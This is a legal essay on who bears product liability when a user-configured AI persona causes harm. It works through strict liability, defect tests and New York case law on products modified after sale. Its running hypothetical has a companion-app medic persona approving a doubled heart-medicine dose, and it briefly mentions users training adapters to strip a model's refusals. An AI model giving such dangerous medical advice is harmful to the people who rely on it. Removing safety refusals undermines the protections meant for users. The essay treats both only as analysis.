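# Who is responsible when a user-configured AI persona causes harm

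## How product liability works and what users can change in an AI persona

Product liability is the branch of injury law that determines when makers and sellers must pay for harm their products cause. American courts developed most of it during the twentieth century, in cases about bottles, lathes, loaders and cars. Injured people and their families now bring claims under the same rules over AI systems whose character users can set, so the persona that caused the harm may be one the maker never saw.

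Suppose a man uses a companion app, a service where people talk with artificial characters. He picks a gruff army medic that a stranger wrote and posted there, and adds his own instruction not to lecture him or send him to a doctor. One night he asks whether he can double his dose of heart medicine. The reply is yes. He doubles it and ends up in hospital.

The medic is a persona, meaning the character, tone and rules of behaviour that an AI system displays. The man could sue the developer, which trained the underlying model; the platform, the service through which people make, share and talk to personas; and the persona author, the stranger who wrote the medic. The developer and the platform are sometimes the same company. They will all argue that the man brought the injury on himself. If he had passed the advice to his mother and she had taken the pills, she would be the victim and he might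 be a defendant too.

Each party involved knows only part of the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain that runs from the developer through "deployers", who adapt a model to a particular purpose, to the user and finally to a recipient who had no part in producing the output. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not how people will use it. The deployer, often smaller and less skilled, adapts it for the setting where harm occurs, and the user knows that setting but may know nothing about the failure modes. The paper, which covers regulation and not injury suits, concludes that putting the whole burden on one party makes that party responsible for things it does not know about or control. Product liability, however, has for sixty years made manufacturers pay for defects they did not know about.

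### Negligence, strict liability and the exploding bottle

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. This is hard to show against a manufacturer, which holds most of the evidence about how it designed and tested the product. Under strict liability, the injured person must instead prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. The seller cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful.

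The classic argument for strict liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut through nerves and muscle. She couldn't identify a specific careless act by the bottler, and a restaurant employee had thrown the glass away. Workers' compensation had paid her $42.60, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a history of the case. The jury awarded her $2,900. The court upheld the verdict because a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that rarely happens without it.

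Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought negligence was the wrong basis for it. He wrote that manufacturers can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others, while the public cannot. An injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. Buyers have neither the means nor the skill to inspect mass-produced goods, so they take them on trust. He added that courts were already inferring negligence so freely that they came close to imposing liability without fault, and he preferred to impose that liability openly.

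Traynor's reasons fit an AI developer rather well, since it can learn from failures across many conversations and correct them for everyone, while users cannot inspect the model. But his opinion ends by limiting the maker's responsibility to safety in "normal and proper use", and to injuries traceable to "the product as it reached the market". A developer will cite that limit, because the medic did not reach the market with an instruction never to mention doctors.

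A majority of the same court adopted Traynor's view in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, and most states followed within a few years, as Clune (2024) recounts in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" set out the common law as rules, included strict liability in section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts. Section 402A, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, sets two conditions that matter for personas. The product must reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold", and the seller must be in the business of selling such products. The later rule on substantial modification developed from the first condition.

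Many persona authors probably don't meet that second condition. In an example from H2O's *Products Liability*, an open casebook, a person who sells a used car to a neighbour is subject to ordinary negligence rules, while a car dealer faces the stricter standard. A hobbyist who posts a free character resembles the private seller, but an author who earns a steady income from personas is more like the dealer. Developers and platforms are plainly in business, so for them the dispute is whether a chatbot is a "product" at all, a question raised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in a federal court in Florida.

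### What counts as a defect

Under strict liability, a maker is liable only for injuries caused by a defect in its product, and owes nothing when a product that works exactly as it should injures someone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (1998) sorts defects into three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked part in one machine out of a million. Software has few such defects because every copy is the same. The closest example would be a server running a corrupted copy of a model.

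A product has a warning defect when the seller left out reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An example of such a warning is a notice beneath the chat window saying that the medic is fictional and has no medical training. Because warnings cost almost nothing, leaving one out tends to look careless after an accident. But H2O observes that too many warnings may desensitize or confuse the people they are meant to protect.

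A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product. Most arguments about personas will be about design defects, and American courts disagree on how to identify them.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. He jumped off after his coworkers shouted to him, and a piece of lumber hit him. The Supreme Court of California held that a product's design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Under either test, the jury judges the product, not the manufacturer's conduct.

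The consumer-expectations test is easier for a plaintiff to meet, but the same court later limited it in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994). A driver claimed that the wheel of her Camaro had broken loose in a collision and smashed the car's floor into her ankles. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers do not know how a car's frame and suspension should behave in every possible crash. Juries may therefore rely on consumer expectations only where users' everyday experience is enough to show that the design fell below minimum safety. In other cases, they must weigh risk against utility, considering how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what the product would have lost.

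The third Restatement dropped consumer expectations as a separate test. It defined a design as defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. In practice, the plaintiff has to present a better design. Many states declined to adopt this approach. Clune, who wants the consumer expectations test available everywhere, finds in her survey that only seven states still apply it in its classic form. Sixteen jurisdictions require both risk-utility analysis and an alternative design. Five states let the plaintiff proceed under either test or both, and California and three others choose the test based on the complexity of the case.

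The choice of test could decide the medic case. Under the consumer expectations test, the man must persuade jurors that no chat character should approve a dangerous dose, and he may not need an engineer's testimony to do it. The platform would reply that he got what he asked for. Under the risk-utility test, he must identify a safeguard that would have kept working while the persona was active. An obvious candidate is training the model to refuse to confirm drug doses. The defendants would then present evidence that this refusal would hinder other users, for instance nurses with legitimate questions or people writing fiction.

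### Causation and the shares of blame

A defect creates liability only if it caused the injury. In California, it must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the injury. In *Soule*, General Motors argued that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the design of the car. The Supreme Court of California agreed that this argument would defeat the claim if true, and that the trial judge should have told the jury so. It let the $1.65 million award stand because the omission had not affected the outcome.

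Applying that reasoning to a configured persona takes more than one comparison. If the man had already decided to take the pills, the reply did not cause the harm. If the base model, the trained model to which the persona is applied, would have approved the dose without the persona, then neither the medic's author nor the man's own instruction caused the harm, but the developer remains a possible cause. Testing this would mean rerunning the question with and without each layer, several times over, because the same model can answer the same question differently.

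Four further ideas govern how the loss falls.

- **Misuse** is use of a product in a way its maker did not intend. It may defeat or reduce a claim, but usually not when the maker should have foreseen it.
- **Modification** is a change to the product after it leaves the maker's hands. It can shift responsibility to whoever made the change.
- **Comparative fault** reduces an injured person's damages by that person's own share of the blame. In some states a large enough share bars the claim altogether.
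- **Joint and several liability** lets the injured person collect the whole award from any one of several liable defendants, though never more than the whole in total. Under several-only liability, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* defines it, each defendant owes no more than its own portion.

Whether liability is several-only or joint and several can greatly change how much a victim collects when one defendant is a hobbyist. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 80 percent of the fault to the persona's author, who has no money, and 20 percent to the platform. Under several-only liability, the victim collects $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the platform pays the full $1 million. Only some states follow this last rule, according to IRMI's entry on *joint and several liability*.

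### What a user can change

Configuration covers any change a user makes to a system's behaviour, from choosing options in a settings menu to training the model further. Developers usually know less about deeper changes and can do less about them afterwards.

| Level | Who makes the change | Where the model runs | Can the developer see or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone settings, custom instructions | User | Developer's servers | Yes, both |
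| Stored memory | The system, from the user's chats and files | Developer's servers | Yes, both |
| Written character description | Persona author | Developer's or platform's servers | Yes if it hosts the model; otherwise the platform can |
| Combined personas | User or persona author | Developer's or platform's servers | As above, though the origin of the parts may be unclear |
| Trained adapter | User or adapter's author | A hosted service or the user's own machine | Only on a service it controls |
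| Merged weights | Anyone who holds the weights | Usually the user's own or a rented machine | Generally neither |

ChatGPT lets users make relatively shallow changes to its persona. They can choose a ready-made personality such as Friendly, Candid or Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further controls that set warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can also write custom instructions, in their own words, about what the system should know and how it should respond, and that these apply to new conversations. On its help page about personalities, OpenAI states that changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. If that holds in practice, a user who picks Cynical changes ChatGPT's tone but not its safety rules. However, this is OpenAI's account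 of its own design, and only testing can show whether changing the tone also affects safety.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system's memory may draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the system selects what is relevant to each reply. After some months, the user is talking to something that neither the user nor OpenAI deliberately configured. The user cannot inspect all of it, because the memory summary leaves details out and the list of sources may not show every factor behind a response. The same page says OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so evidence of the system's state on the day of an injury could disappear before a lawsuit begins. Switching memory off also does not stop limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, which would interest a litigator because the company keeps some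 ability to act on what it can see.

A written character description is a block of text that the software places before the conversation, often called a "system prompt". OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* recommends this technique to programmers who build on its models. The description does not change the model, and deleting it removes the character. The person using a character may not have written its description. On Character.AI, which has more than 20 million monthly users, people build chatbots for others to talk to, as Lee and Joseph describe in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI*. The author may never meet the person who relies on the character, and that person may never read the description.

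Users can also combine personas, most simply by pasting two descriptions together. For example, the man might combine the medic with a daredevil who mocks caution. Each character might be harmless alone, but neither author wrote or tested the combination. He can still undo it just by deleting text.

An adapter changes the model's calculations. A model consists largely of tables of numbers called weights. One such table, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation, the user leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, on example conversations. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W, so the adapter file is small enough to share easily. Unloading it restores the base model. Some developers offer this training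 on their own servers, where they can screen the examples and withdraw the adapter. If a developer has published its weights for download, a user can train an adapter at home, and the developer may never learn that it exists.

A user can merge weights by permanently adding BA to W and saving the sum as a new table, or by averaging the tables of two compatible models, for instance 0.5W₁ + 0.5W₂. The merged file no longer stores each contribution separately. Anyone who kept the original files can go back to them, but someone who receives only the merged file cannot tell from its numbers alone which part came from whom. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw in the base model, it cannot correct the copies already on other people's machines.

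## Machine guards removed after sale: the New York cases on substantial modification

The rules on changing a product after sale come largely from cases about accidents in factories and shops. In a typical case, a manufacturer sells a machine with a guard, the employer removes the guard because it slows the work, and a worker loses a hand. Workers' compensation generally prevents the worker from suing the employer for negligence, so the worker sues the manufacturer, which argues that the machine was safe when it left the factory. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, addressed this defense in four decisions between 1980 and 2014.

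### A hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic moulding machine closed on his hand. The New York Court of Appeals decided his case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, in 1980. The machine pressed two plates together to form a mould. Reed-Prentice, the manufacturer, had put a metal gate with a Plexiglas window in front of the plates and wired it so that opening the gate broke an electrical circuit, which kept the plates from closing while an operator was reaching in.

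This did not suit Plastic Jewel, which moulded beads directly onto a continuous nylon cord and had to pull the finished string out between cycles. The company cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the window. The gate still shut and the circuit still worked, but a hand could now reach through the hole.

Reed-Prentice knew about the practice. Before the sale, its representatives had visited the plant and seen two identical machines with holes in their gates, and the plant manager had asked whether Reed-Prentice could design a gate that suited the work. Reed-Prentice also sent a letter complaining that its customer had "completely flaunted the safeties" and saying it would not change its design. The jury put 40 percent of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on the employer.

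The Court of Appeals overturned the verdict. It held that a manufacturer is not liable, in strict liability or negligence, if someone substantially alters the product after sale and the alteration is the proximate cause of the injury. A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.

Robinson's lawyers had relied on foreseeability. The same court had held in *Micallef v. Miehle Co.* that New York manufacturers must design for unintended uses they should expect, and Reed-Prentice's staff had seen two machines with holes like the one that led to Robinson's injury. But the court used foreseeability to determine how safe a product must be when it leaves the factory, not to make the manufacturer answerable for a weakness that somebody else adds later. It gave the example of a screwdriver, whose maker should expect people to pry open cans with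 it and must therefore make the shank strong enough. If the shank snaps, it was too weak on the day of sale. The moulding machine could not have injured Robinson with its gate intact, and the court declined to apply foreseeability to a customer "consciously bypassing built-in safety features".

The judges also worried that a contrary rule would require a manufacturer to follow each machine through every resale and guard against whatever the next owner did to it. They acknowledged that workers' compensation might leave an injured worker with no claim against the employer who had created the danger, but did not think this justified shifting the employer's responsibility to the manufacturer.

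Judge Jacob Fuchsberg dissented, citing facts that weaken the majority's position. Plastic Jewel had bought three such machines from Reed-Prentice before this one and had cut the same hole in each. The machine could not make the customer's product without the hole, so it was safe only for work the plant did not do. Robinson's expert said that Reed-Prentice could have fitted hand controls for $200, which would have stopped the machine unless the operator was pressing two widely spaced buttons, or converted the gate to open vertically for $400 to $500. The machine itself cost $28,000. Fuchsberg compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a boy, and argued that Reed-Prentice had at least been negligent in failing to warn the workers.

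Not all courts elsewhere have followed New York. In *Brown v. U.S. Stove Co.*, the court criticized *Robinson* and other decisions for excusing manufacturers without regard to whether the alteration was foreseeable. The rule survives in New York, although the New York Court of Appeals has since narrowed it three times.

### A guard made to come off

Pablo Lopez drove a forklift in a paper warehouse. In June 1975 a large roll of paper fell from a raised pallet onto his head and left him quadriplegic. The forklift's manufacturer, Clark Equipment, had supplied an overhead guard, but the employer had taken it off so the forklift could fit inside trucks. According to the intermediate appeal dissent in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.*, the employer had removed the guards from two of its eight forklifts and had a rule that those two were only for trucks. On the day of the accident, a shipping clerk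 sent Lopez to unstack paper with one of them.

In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), New York's Appellate Division reversed a trial judge who had applied *Robinson* to reject any claim based solely on the removal of a forklift's guard. Plastic Jewel had permanently ruined the gate in *Robinson*, whereas the guard on Clark's forklift came off easily and the forklift could do more without it. A jury might therefore conclude that Clark had built the forklift partly for use without the guard.

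New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, agreed in a short memorandum, *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986). It pointed to evidence that Clark had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift to permit its use without the guard. Because of that evidence, Clark could not obtain summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim before trial because the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Before Clark could be held liable, a jury would still have to find that a forklift with a detachable guard was not reasonably safe.

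The dissenting justice in the lower court thought this punished Clark for doing the right thing, since a fixed guard would have kept the forklift out of trucks and selling it with no guard would have been worse. The dissent argued that Lopez was asking for a second safeguard, an interlock to stop the forks rising above the driver's head while the guard was off, and that under *Robinson* manufacturers did not have to prevent users from circumventing a guard they had already supplied. The objection has some force, because Lopez's employer had its own rule and ignored it. But Clark, unlike Reed-Prentice, sold a machine meant to work both with and without its guard, so it had to consider what would happen when a driver left the guard off for work that required it.

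### Why the duty to warn survives

Luis Liriano was also 17, had recently immigrated, and had worked in a supermarket's meat department for a week when a grinder caught his hand in 1993. Hobart had made the machine in or before 1961 and attached its guard with three rivets. According to the parties' briefs, as described in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999), the guard stayed on for more than thirty years until the supermarket, Super Associated, removed it a few weeks before the accident. Hobart began putting labels on new grinders in 1962 telling users not to remove the guard, but Liriano's grinder was too old to have one.

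The trial judge dismissed the design claim because the guard had been sound and someone had forced it off. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, then asked the New York Court of Appeals whether a failure-to-warn claim could survive when the design claim had failed. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the court answered that it could, explaining that *Robinson*'s discussion of foreseeability concerned design. A manufacturer cannot design a machine that no future owner can alter, but it can often warn cheaply about an alteration it has reason to expect. Hobart knew that customers were forcing guards off. Foreseeability therefore counts in a failure-to-warn claim, even though it did not help Robinson's design claim.

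The case went back to the federal judges, who had to decide whether a warning could have given Liriano any new information, since everyone knows that meat grinders are dangerous. In the Second Circuit's *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that a warning can both identify a danger and inform people of a safer alternative. A road sign reading "Steep Grade" describes what drivers can see for themselves, but a sign directing them to a flatter road gives them a choice they did not know they had. Similarly, a worker may understand that an open grinder cuts fingers and still not know that the machine came with a guard, that guards are available, or that he can ask for one.

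Hobart also objected that Liriano had offered no evidence that he would have obeyed a label. Calabresi held that Liriano did not need any. When conduct is negligent because it tends to cause a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, the defendant must produce evidence that its negligence made no difference.

Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a partner in a San Francisco firm, attacked this reasoning. They noted that Liriano could not read English. An earlier label, which told users to keep their fingers out of the grinder and push the meat with a stick, had disappeared by the time of the accident. They complained that the court had presumed causation without asking whether such facts made the presumption reasonable. They have a point about Liriano himself, although he might have understood a picture, and a colleague or manager might have read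 the words.

The jury assigned 5 percent of the fault to Hobart, 95 percent to the supermarket, and none to Liriano. The trial judge considered it unreasonable to assign Liriano nothing, and he was assigned one-third of the fault in a second trial limited to that question. If the remaining two-thirds is divided in the original ratio, Hobart bears about 3.3 percent of the total fault and the supermarket about 63.3 percent. A manufacturer liable only for failing to warn may therefore bear a small share of the fault.

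Later courts have continued to reject design claims when a product was substantially modified after sale, while allowing some warning claims to proceed. In *Gian v Cincinnati Inc* (2005), a New York Appellate Division case, a metalworker's foot hit the switch of a press while he was changing a die, and the press crushed his hand. His design claim failed because his employer had changed the switch several times since 1965. His warning claim survived because the manufacturer pointed to two safer ways of changing dies but did not show that the worker knew of either.

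In *Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc* (2024), the Second Circuit reached the opposite result on warnings. Butchers found that a grinder's guard slowed them down, so they had a colleague remove it. He tried a hammer, then spent 10 to 15 minutes cutting the guard off with an angle grinder. An apprentice, Isojon Khusenov, later lost his right arm below the elbow. His design claim failed as Robinson's had. His warning claim failed because he testified that he knew exactly what the blades could do. The order, which does not bind later courts, does not discuss the safer alternative that had mattered so much in 1999. But this machine had a label warning users not to run it with the guard removed or damaged, a warning Hobart had left out.

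### The post-hole digger

In all these cases the guard worked until someone removed it. But in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), a New York Court of Appeals case, the guard had already fallen apart when it was removed.

The machine was a post-hole digger, a large spiral blade, or auger, powered by a tractor through a spinning driveline. A bolt and nut stuck out from the rotating collar where the driveline met the gearbox, and a bell-shaped plastic shield covered them. The machine's decals and manual warned users never to run it without its shields.

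Peter Smith, a grape farmer, bought the digger in 1996 and drilled 1,000 to 2,000 post holes a year in his vineyard. Between 5 and 10 percent were for end posts, which had to go in deeper and at an angle. For those he drove the whole auger and part of the gearbox into the earth, so the shield hit the ground. The shield began to break after two or three years. He reattached it with larger and larger washers, and after about four years of use he or one of his workers took off what was left. He testified that he didn't buy another because it was "only going to get bent up, broke up ...".

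In October 2004 he lent the digger to a friend, Gary Hoover, who was putting up a fence and did not know the shield was missing. Hoover asked his stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, to steady the gearbox while he worked the controls from the tractor seat. She was 16 and had never seen a post-hole digger in use. Her jacket pocket caught on the nut, and the driveline pulled her in and tore off her right arm above the elbow. The following June the farmer bought a new shield for $40 and fitted it in 15 to 30 minutes.

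Bowers claimed that the protruding bolt and the plastic shield were design defects. Her engineer said that a steel shield, or a guard built in so that the digger could not run without it, would have cost little more. The testing evidence also helped her. The shield's maker had frozen one shield and hit it once with a weight, and had pushed one from the side once with 270 pounds of force. Nobody had tested a shield against the ground, although an engineer at SMC, which manufactured the digger, admitted that shields had occasionally touched the ground in SMC's field trials.

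The trial judge dismissed the failure-to-warn claim because of the decals. The farmer, SMC and two component makers settled on the third day of trial. After four weeks, the jury returned a verdict of $8,811,587.29 and divided the fault as follows.

| Party | Part in the accident | Share | Share of the verdict, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNH America | Distributed the digger | 35% | $3.08 million |
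| SMC | Manufactured it | 30% | $2.64 million |
| Peter Smith | Removed the shield and did not replace it | 30% | $2.64 million |
| Gary Hoover | Borrowed and operated it | 3% | $264,000 |
| Niagara Frontier | Sold it | 2% | $176,000 |

CNH and Niagara appealed, arguing that *Robinson* should have ended the case before trial. By six votes to one, the judges disagreed.

Judge Sheila Abdus-Salaam's majority opinion starts from a condition in the earlier rule, that the alteration must make a *safe* product dangerous. Plastic Jewel had cut into a working gate, but the farmer, by his account, had unbolted only the remains of a shield that no longer protected anyone, so removing them made the digger no more dangerous. The danger came from whatever had destroyed the shield, and if that was ordinary digging, a jury could blame the design.

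CNH replied that the digging was not ordinary, because the farmer had misused the machine by forcing the shield into the earth. The majority considered foreseeability here and explained why doing so was consistent with *Robinson*. A manufacturer need not foresee that someone will disable a sound safeguard, but it must foresee how people will operate the product and build the safeguard to withstand that use. To win on this point before trial, CNH had to prove that contact with the ground was unforeseeable, and testimony from its own side made that difficult. The manual told users not to bury the auger past its spiral blade because the machine would bind and overload, but it did not mention the shield.

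The majority found the farmer's failure to spend $40 a closer question. Owners have to maintain their machines, and the majority did not accept Bowers's broader argument that a guard must always last as long as the product it protects. It indicated that the case might have come out differently if CNH had proved that the shield was a sound part with a known lifespan, like brake pads. But two of CNH's engineers had testified that a shield should last the life of the machine unless someone abused it. The New York Court of Appeals held that an owner does not have to keep replacing a defective safety part, even when the replacement is cheap. The farmer's neglect could also make him liable, and the jury had assigned him 30 percent of the liability.

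### Judge Smith's dissent

Judge Robert Smith thought his colleagues were avoiding the obvious. In his view, the digger was safe when sold, since both sides agreed that it could not have injured Bowers with its shield on. Its decals included a simple drawing of more or less what happened to her. The farmer disregarded the manual, battered the shield to pieces, threw it away and decided not to spend $40 and half an hour on another few years of protection. The designers had made two honest mistakes at worst, and nobody suggested they had done so to save money.

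He asked whether anyone would hesitate to say that the farmer should pay if the designer and the farmer were equally rich. The jury had put two-thirds of the fault on the companies, which he attributed to "soak-the-rich fact-finding", and he regarded the *Robinson* rule as one of the few legal devices for restraining it.

His legal argument is harder to answer than his remarks about juries. In *Robinson* the manufacturer had known what its customer was doing and still won, so he saw no reason for CNH to lose just because it could have predicted a farmer's carelessness. He also thought it irrelevant that a jury might find the design negligent, because a plaintiff in a design case always has to show negligence. He reasoned that a defence available only to careful manufacturers would protect only those who would have won anyway.

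Judge Smith had pressed the same point at the oral argument in *Hoover*. Bowers's lawyer argued that the earlier case was different because Plastic Jewel had made a "conscious effort" to cut a working guard. Smith replied that the farmer had made a conscious effort to save forty dollars, and asked why one was worse than the other.

The majority has a good answer as far as the shield is concerned. Its rule still bars a plaintiff who can show only that the manufacturer might have made a sound guard harder to defeat. Robinson had such evidence in the $200 hand controls and would presumably still lose, as Khusenov did ten years after *Hoover*.

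The bolt is a harder problem because it was harmless under an intact shield and, as CNH's lawyer told the judges, every guard has a dangerous component behind it. If a plaintiff can avoid the modification rule by challenging the component's design, little of the rule remains. The court did not have to settle this, since it upheld findings that the bolt, the shield or both were defective, without saying which.

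### The New York test

Taken together, the decisions give a court these questions to work through when someone has changed a product after sale.

1. **Was the product reasonably safe when the manufacturer sold it?** This covers the intended uses and the foreseeable misuses, and it includes the safeguard's own design. A defendant that wants the claim dismissed before trial has to show that the product was not defective. If the plaintiff answers with real evidence that the safeguard was badly designed and contributed to the injury, a jury decides.
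2. **Did the manufacturer purposely make the product usable without the safeguard?** If there is evidence that it did, removing the safeguard does not defeat the claim, and a jury considers whether selling the product in that form was reasonably safe.
3. **Did someone substantially alter the product after sale?** Destroying the usefulness of a key safety feature is enough. Clearing away a feature that has already failed through its own bad design may not be.
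4. **Did the alteration make a safe product dangerous, and was it the proximate cause of the injury?** If so, the design claim fails, even if the manufacturer saw the alteration coming.
5. **Should the manufacturer have warned about the alteration?** Foreseeability matters here. The claim can still fail if the victim already knew everything a warning would have conveyed, or if the danger was so obvious that a warning would have added nothing.

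### Defeating a safeguard and using a setting

Liability for a configured persona depends largely on whether the user defeated a safeguard or used a setting that the maker supplied. If a model's refusals of dangerous medical requests worked properly, a user who downloads it and trains an adapter to remove them is in Plastic Jewel's position. The developer can then invoke *Robinson* even if it knew that people make such adapters, though it may still be liable for inadequate warnings.

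The man who told his army medic persona not to send him to a doctor typed that instruction into a box the platform provided for instructions. His lawyer would argue that nobody altered the product, and would compare him with Lopez's employer, which ran a forklift in a condition the manufacturer had arguably built it for. The platform would have to show that it had kept a separate safeguard in place and that he had bypassed it. If the persona's caution failed during ordinary role-play, the closer comparison is the plastic shield, and the lawyer would ask whether anyone had tested the persona against that kind of use.

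Supplying the setting does not by itself make the platform liable. New York also lets a manufacturer offer safety equipment as an option and leave the decision to an informed buyer. The Federalist Society's *New York Court Weakens Product Liability Defenses* lists conditions for this, including that the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the equipment in some normal uses, and that the buyer can weigh the benefits and risks of going without it. A hospital that configures a model for its own pharmacists might meet these conditions. Someone using a companion app probably would not, because he cannot know which of the model's precautions his instruction has turned off.

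## Unintended uses and changes a maker should expect

In *Robinson*, the manufacturer was not liable because its customer had cut through a working guard. Most misuse doesn't alter the product, as when people stand on chairs or ask fictional characters for medical advice. New York holds manufacturers liable for such misuse if they should have expected it. New Jersey and several other states apply the same rule to altered products.

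### The printer's hand

Paul Micallef had been running a photo-offset press for eight months when, in January 1969, he noticed a "hickie", a speck of foreign matter on the plate that leaves a blemish on the page. Printers removed hickies by holding a strip of plastic lightly against the plate as it spun. Micallef told his foreman, who warned him to be careful. On his second attempt, the rollers pulled in the plastic and his hand, and he could not reach the shut-off button.

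The worker knew the danger. But stopping the press meant losing at least three hours, so workers in the industry customarily did the job with the machine running, and the manufacturer's representatives had watched his coworkers do it. An engineer testified that at least three kinds of guard would have kept a hand out without interfering with the work. Two of them had been available for over 30 years.

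In *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (1976), the New York Court of Appeals abandoned a rule that required manufacturers to deal only with hidden dangers. Under that rule, Micallef had no claim because the danger from the open rollers was obvious. Judge Cooke wrote that manufacturers must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks in a product's intended use and in any "unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use". He borrowed a Washington court's argument that the old rule encouraged bad design as long as the flaws were obvious.

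This is a duty of reasonable care, and Cooke did not require machines to be accident-proof. The cost of a precaution counts, and he noted that nobody at the trial had shown what the guards would cost compared with the press. The obviousness of the danger still counts against a careless victim. Micallef was granted a new trial but was not awarded damages.

The manufacturer in the case had watched the printers at work. An AI developer whose own records show people asking role-play characters about drug doses would be in much the same position.

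### A throwing star and a scented candle

A manufacturer may also have to anticipate a misuse it has never observed. Yessenia Lugo was six when an eight-year-old neighbour, Brian Franks, threw part of a toy and hit her in the left eye. The toy was a plastic figure of Voltron, the robot hero of a television cartoon, sold for children aged four and up, and the part was an eight-pointed star that came off the figure's hand. Justice Kassal recounted on the first appeal that Voltron threw this weapon at his enemies in the cartoon and once cut the ears off one of them. The packaging had no warning, and a witness for the manufacturer, LJN Toys, conceded that the part was a "throwing star".

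In *Lugo v. LJN Toys, Ltd* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals sent a claim against a toy maker to a jury. Lugo offered expert evidence that a part of the toy was defective because it came off, and that children could be expected to throw it after seeing Voltron do so on television.

Justice Sullivan, dissenting in the court below, noted that Brian had denied imitating Voltron. He had been throwing the star at a basement wall when Yessenia stood up and turned into its path. Brian's testimony weakens the argument that the cartoon caused this throw. It does less to answer the design claim, because a detachable star modelled on a thrown weapon is likely to be thrown whether or not the child is imitating the cartoon. The toy had also passed tests for sharp points and edges, but Kassal treated compliance with safety regulations as some evidence of care, not as a complete defence.

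In *Lugo*, the maker had reason to expect the unintended use largely because of how the character was presented to children. Likewise, a platform that promotes an army medic persona should expect users to ask it medical questions.

*Moran v. Faberge*, decided by the Maryland Court of Appeals in 1975, involved a stranger misuse. One night in 1969, Nancy Moran, 17, and Randy Williams, 15, were in a basement when they decided that a lit candle was not scented. Williams poured some of Faberge's Tigress cologne onto the candle, below the flame. The cologne burst into flame and burned Moran's neck and breasts. It was about 82 percent alcohol, and its vapour could ignite at 73 degrees Fahrenheit. Faberge's officials knew that it was flammable, but the company put a warning on the aerosol version and not on the bottle.

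A jury awarded Moran $27,000, the trial judge set the verdict aside, and Maryland's highest court restored it. Judge Digges reasoned that Faberge could be liable without foreseeing that someone would pour cologne on a candle, as long as the harm fell within a "general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated. Cologne and open flames are both normal in a home, so a jury could find that Faberge should have expected them to come into contact. A warning would have required a little extra printing.

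Judge O'Donnell, dissenting, was willing to assume that Faberge owed a warning to a woman who accidentally knocked her cologne onto a burning candle, but he did not think it owed one to someone who used the cologne to scent the candle. The product had gone 27 years without an accident. Faberge's lawyer had asked whether a distiller would be liable if somebody poured strong rum on a candle to scent it.

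The two judges largely agreed on the law but differed over how specifically to describe the event that Faberge had to foresee, and that choice nearly decides the case. The majority's general description suits a warning claim, since one short warning about flames would have covered both the spill and the candle. It is more doubtful for a design claim, because a safeguard that stops one kind of accident may do nothing about another. In the medic case, the plaintiff's lawyer will describe the event generally, as a user relying on a chatbot for advice about his pills, while the platform will say more specifically that he believed a fictional soldier that a stranger had created and that he himself had forbidden to mention doctors.

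### New Jersey's answer to *Robinson*

In two 1984 cases, the Supreme Court of New Jersey gave a narrow reading to section 402A's condition that a product reach the user without substantial change. Read literally, the condition would end a strict liability claim whenever someone had made an important change to the product before it reached the user.

Manuel Soler operated a die-casting machine, which closed the two halves of a mould, filled it with molten metal and opened again. The machine was sold without a safety gate or an interlock to cut the power while a worker was reaching in, and the worker had to press a button to start each cycle. Soler's employer added a gate and a trip wire that started the next cycle when a finished piece hit it while falling. One day a piece stuck. Soler testified that he opened the gate and freed the piece, and that the mould then closed on his hand. His supervisor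 remembered the gate being shut, with Soler's arm under it. The trial judge dismissed the case because the trip wire had produced "an entirely different functional machine".

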